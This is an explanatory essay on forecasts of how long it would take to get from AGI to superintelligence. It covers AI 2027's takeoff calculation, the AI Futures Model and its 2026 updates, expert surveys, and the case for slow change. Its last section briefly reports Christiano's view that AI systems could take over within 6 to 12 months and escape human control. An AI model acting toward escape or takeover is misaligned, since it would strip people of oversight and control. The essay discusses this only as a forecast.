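*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of a short takeoff, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company that automates its own research. In the version where the company keeps racing, it has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence that December. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

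The calculation behind the story is in a companion paper, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). Kokotajlo and Lifland take as given that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimate only how long the later milestones would take. For each step between milestones, they estimate how many years human researchers would need with no help from AI and no increase in training compute. They then estimate how many times faster the work would go with AI.

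| Milestone | Median date | Human-only time to the next milestone | Speed-up of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: codes as well as the best engineer, much faster | March 2027 | 4 years | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all AI research | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
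| ASI: vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task | April 2028 | | 2,000 times |

Their simulation raises the speed-up gradually between milestones. A simple formula comes close to its result. If a step needs *T* years of human work, and the speed-up grows smoothly from *a* to *b* as the work proceeds, the step takes

*T* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

years. That gives about 4.8 months for the first step, 3.6 for the second and 1.9 for the third, so 118 years of human research fits into roughly ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland get a median of about a year, because their simulation also includes much slower cases.

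The first step takes nearly half of the ten months, although it needs only 4 of the 118 years of work. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much a superhuman coder would speed up research. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. They estimate that the first step would take 0.3 years, while four forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimate 0.55.

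The later steps depend on guesses that could be wrong by enormous factors. The 80% range for the 95-year step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the range for the arrival of ASI runs from June 2027 to after 2100. "About a year" is therefore the middle of a forecast that also includes three months and most of a century. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge relying substantially on intuition. Genewein and colleagues warn that under exponential or faster growth, small uncertainties expand so quickly that a median may not be much use for decisions.

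### A slower model, with more routes to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group. In December 2025 the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced its earlier calculations with a single model of both the date and the gap. The model starts from the automated coder, which can replace a leading company's entire coding staff and is a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder. It also adds a milestone before ASI, a system that can match or beat leading specialists in almost every kind of mental work. This milestone is the model's closest to the stricter definitions of AGI.

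Most of the difference between a fast and a slow takeoff in this model comes from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. By 2026 Lifland estimated that the best researcher at a company gets about four times as much value out of each experiment as the median one, which is a lead of two doublings. To count as a superintelligent AI researcher, a system must lead the best researcher by twice as many doublings. On Lifland's figure that is four doublings, so the system would have to get 16 times as much value out of each experiment as the best researcher.

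Better research taste speeds up research, which in turn improves taste. In the AI 2027 calculations, each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling take 1.2 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four months, ten doublings would take about 13 months at the first ratio and nearly nine years at the second.

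That exaggerates the practical difference, because the new model also includes growth in computing power and better coding, which keep progress going when taste isn't enough. The uncertainty is also large. In 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. The AI Futures Project based its estimate of how quickly taste improves on how long AI has taken to move through the human range on other measures. That has taken anywhere from a few years to about half a century, so the evidence supports a wide range of estimates.

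With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of getting from the automated coder to ASI in under a year and a 43% chance of under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out how AI could speed up chip production and the wider economy. Even a small change in the starting point changes the odds. Starting from the superhuman coder instead, the model gives a 38% chance that the takeoff is as fast as AI 2027's median of about a year.

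Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on dates. In its simulations, an early start tends to go with a fast takeoff, because the conditions that help AI reach the first milestone also help it reach the others. He suspects that takeoff could instead be faster if full automation came late, because companies would have built up vast amounts of computing power by then, and the first system capable of it could use all that power at once. Both arguments seem reasonable, so a change in the expected date of AGI shouldn't automatically change anyone's estimate of the time between AGI and superintelligence.

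### What changed in 2026

In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches the top experts also moved earlier by about a year and a half, so the expected gap between the two milestones hardly changed.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a new way to date the automated coder, based on "coding uplift", or how many times faster AI makes a company's engineers. They assume that the extra speed, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed has to rise from 1 to 19:

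log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months

That puts the arrival of the automated coder at about May 2028, but today's uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated an average uplift of about 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low. An uplift of 1.2 would push the date back to about May 2029.

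The August update also made the takeoff somewhat slower. Earlier versions of the model let a company benefit from better software immediately, whereas the new one makes it train an AI model first. Ord calls this delay the generation time. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast that month, suspected that the model missed other similar delays. He therefore added a 25% chance of a six-month minimum for the period from the automated coder to top-expert AI. To allow for automated chip production, he also capped the period at two, five or ten years in some of his simulations.

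The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* states that all these dates assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible, which the AI Futures Project had previously left unclear. A pause or a government-imposed slowdown would lengthen the gap without showing that the model was wrong.

### Years of progress in a few months

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden avoid the problem of defining superintelligence by forecasting an amount of progress. They start from AI that can do all AI research and combine three uncertain quantities: how much this AI speeds up progress at first, how quickly ideas get harder to find, and how far software can improve before reaching its limits. They measure progress in years at the recent pace, counting gains from both hardware and software. They estimate about a 60% chance that, once such AI exists,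 developers would make more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that they would make more than ten.

AI made roughly three years of progress between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview. A jump of that size in less than a year would be startling, but it isn't clear that it would take AI from the level of a top researcher to superintelligence, and by Genewein and colleagues' strict standard it might well not. Davidson and Houlden's probabilities are therefore compatible with a takeoff of several years.

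The AI Futures Project thinks research taste is a more natural unit than theirs, which expresses gains as extra researchers working in parallel. It also points out that their model holds computing power fixed. Companies would presumably keep buying chips, which would add to the progress.

### What researchers say in surveys

In its surveys, AI Impacts asked AI researchers to assume that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to say how likely machines were to be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of that point and within 30.

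| Survey | People surveyed | Responses to the whole survey | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | authors at two leading machine-learning conferences | 352 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 10% | 60% |

These researchers expected a much slower takeoff than the AI Futures Project does, even though their estimates start from a later point, when a machine can beat people at every task, including physical ones. Most definitions of AGI require much less than that. But both surveys came before GPT-4 and before AI wrote most of the code at the companies that build it, so they are weak evidence about what researchers think now.

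The answers also depend on wording. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because occupations are made up of tasks. Answers also differed depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of an event by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability. The AI Futures Project concludes that most experts haven't thought deeply about forecasting AGI. The same is probably true of forecasting the time between AGI and superintelligence, which is harder to imagine.

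Many other forecasts cited in this debate concern only the date of AGI. For example, an aggregate of questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 when the AI Futures Project cited it in December 2025. Someone could accept that forecast and expect a takeoff of any length.

### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish four stages, each with its own limits on how fast it can go: inventing a method, building useful products with it, getting people to use them, and reorganising work around them. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine or driving, people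 also have to collect experience slowly and carefully before they can trust a machine with more. On this view, as Genewein and colleagues summarise it, AGI might matter no more than the internet or smartphones, and societies would have time to adapt.

The usual reply is that AI research avoids most of these delays, because a company can use a better model in its own research without persuading a hospital to buy it or a regulator to approve it. Chan and colleagues note that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. AI systems could therefore become far more capable while most businesses were still learning to use the previous ones.

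This seems right about AI research, but it doesn't show that the systems would soon be superhuman at everything else. A model might need years of real cases to become a better surgeon, negotiator or factory manager than the best people, and it can only get them if people let it do the work. Slow adoption would then delay gains in capability as well as their effects. The AI Futures Project admits that its step from ability at AI research to general ability is very rough, and its quickest takeoffs depend on that step. Chan and colleagues also think that AI could be superhuman in fields like mathematics and cybersecurity long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

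They agree with Narayanan and Kapoor more than the idea of an intelligence explosion might suggest. They write that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because people would still have to run experiments, set up supplies of specialised materials and comply with regulations. A takeoff could last one year in the laboratory while the changes outside it took decades. It would then be slow by Christiano's definition, which uses world output, but fast by a definition based on test results.

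### How earlier forecasts have done

Nobody can check a forecast of the gap until AI has reached both AGI and superintelligence, so the track record consists almost entirely of forecasts of AGI. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, based on the brain's computing power. That was wrong, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040 and predicted that machines would far surpass people by 2050. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI for 2029 since 1999, and put his "singularity", when machine intelligence vastly exceeds all human intelligence, in 2045. Their forecasts imply gaps of about 10 and 16 years, much longer than the gaps in most recent forecasts.

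The AI Futures Project thinks that Moravec, Kurzweil and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, who gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, have forecast surprisingly well compared with their contemporaries. It may be right, but of these forecasts only Moravec's first date has come due. More recent models based on computing power have mostly underestimated how fast their inputs would improve. A model by Davidson put AGI in 2040, but computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. With newer data, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

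AI 2027 is easier to check because it made many dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the measurable ones had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed when averaged over categories, or 75% when averaged over individual predictions. In July they revised the overall figure to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. The scenario's description of automated coding in early 2026 was roughly accurate, but its prediction that China would combine its AI projects by mid-2026 appears to have been wrong.

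AI 2027 spread the takeoff over 2027. At 65% of the scenario's speed, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But this assumes that the takeoff would slow by the same factor as the years before it. The grading doesn't support that assumption, because everything graded happened while people still did most of the research. AI 2027 could be completely wrong about what happens once AI takes over the research, even if it is nearly right about the earlier period. Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own work, though they published the individual results.

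Between April and December 2025, the date their model gave for a superhuman coder moved from 2027 or 2028 to about 2032. Most of the change came from better modelling, including the correction of a failure to account for diminishing returns to software research, and only a small part came from new evidence. Forecasts of the gap between AGI and superintelligence use the same kind of reasoning with even less data, so they could easily move by years too.

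### November 2026

METR's study of Anthropic led several people to expect faster progress. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes the reactions, including another update from the AI Futures Project. Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in 2018, now thinks that very rapid progress could begin very soon, that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that companies should pause until they are much better at alignment and security. A system might escape human control without being better than people at everything, so his takeover estimate isn't quite a forecast of superintelligence.

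Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's new estimate. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people now overreact by expecting full superintelligence in 2027, but that giving it almost no chance is also a mistake.

Earlier forecasts for 2027 had met more doubt. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true.

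Zvi sometimes uses "superintelligence" for any system that can fully automate AI research. In the AI Futures Project's scheme, that system would still be several milestones short of ASI, and 114 of the 118 years of human research in the AI 2027 calculation would remain.
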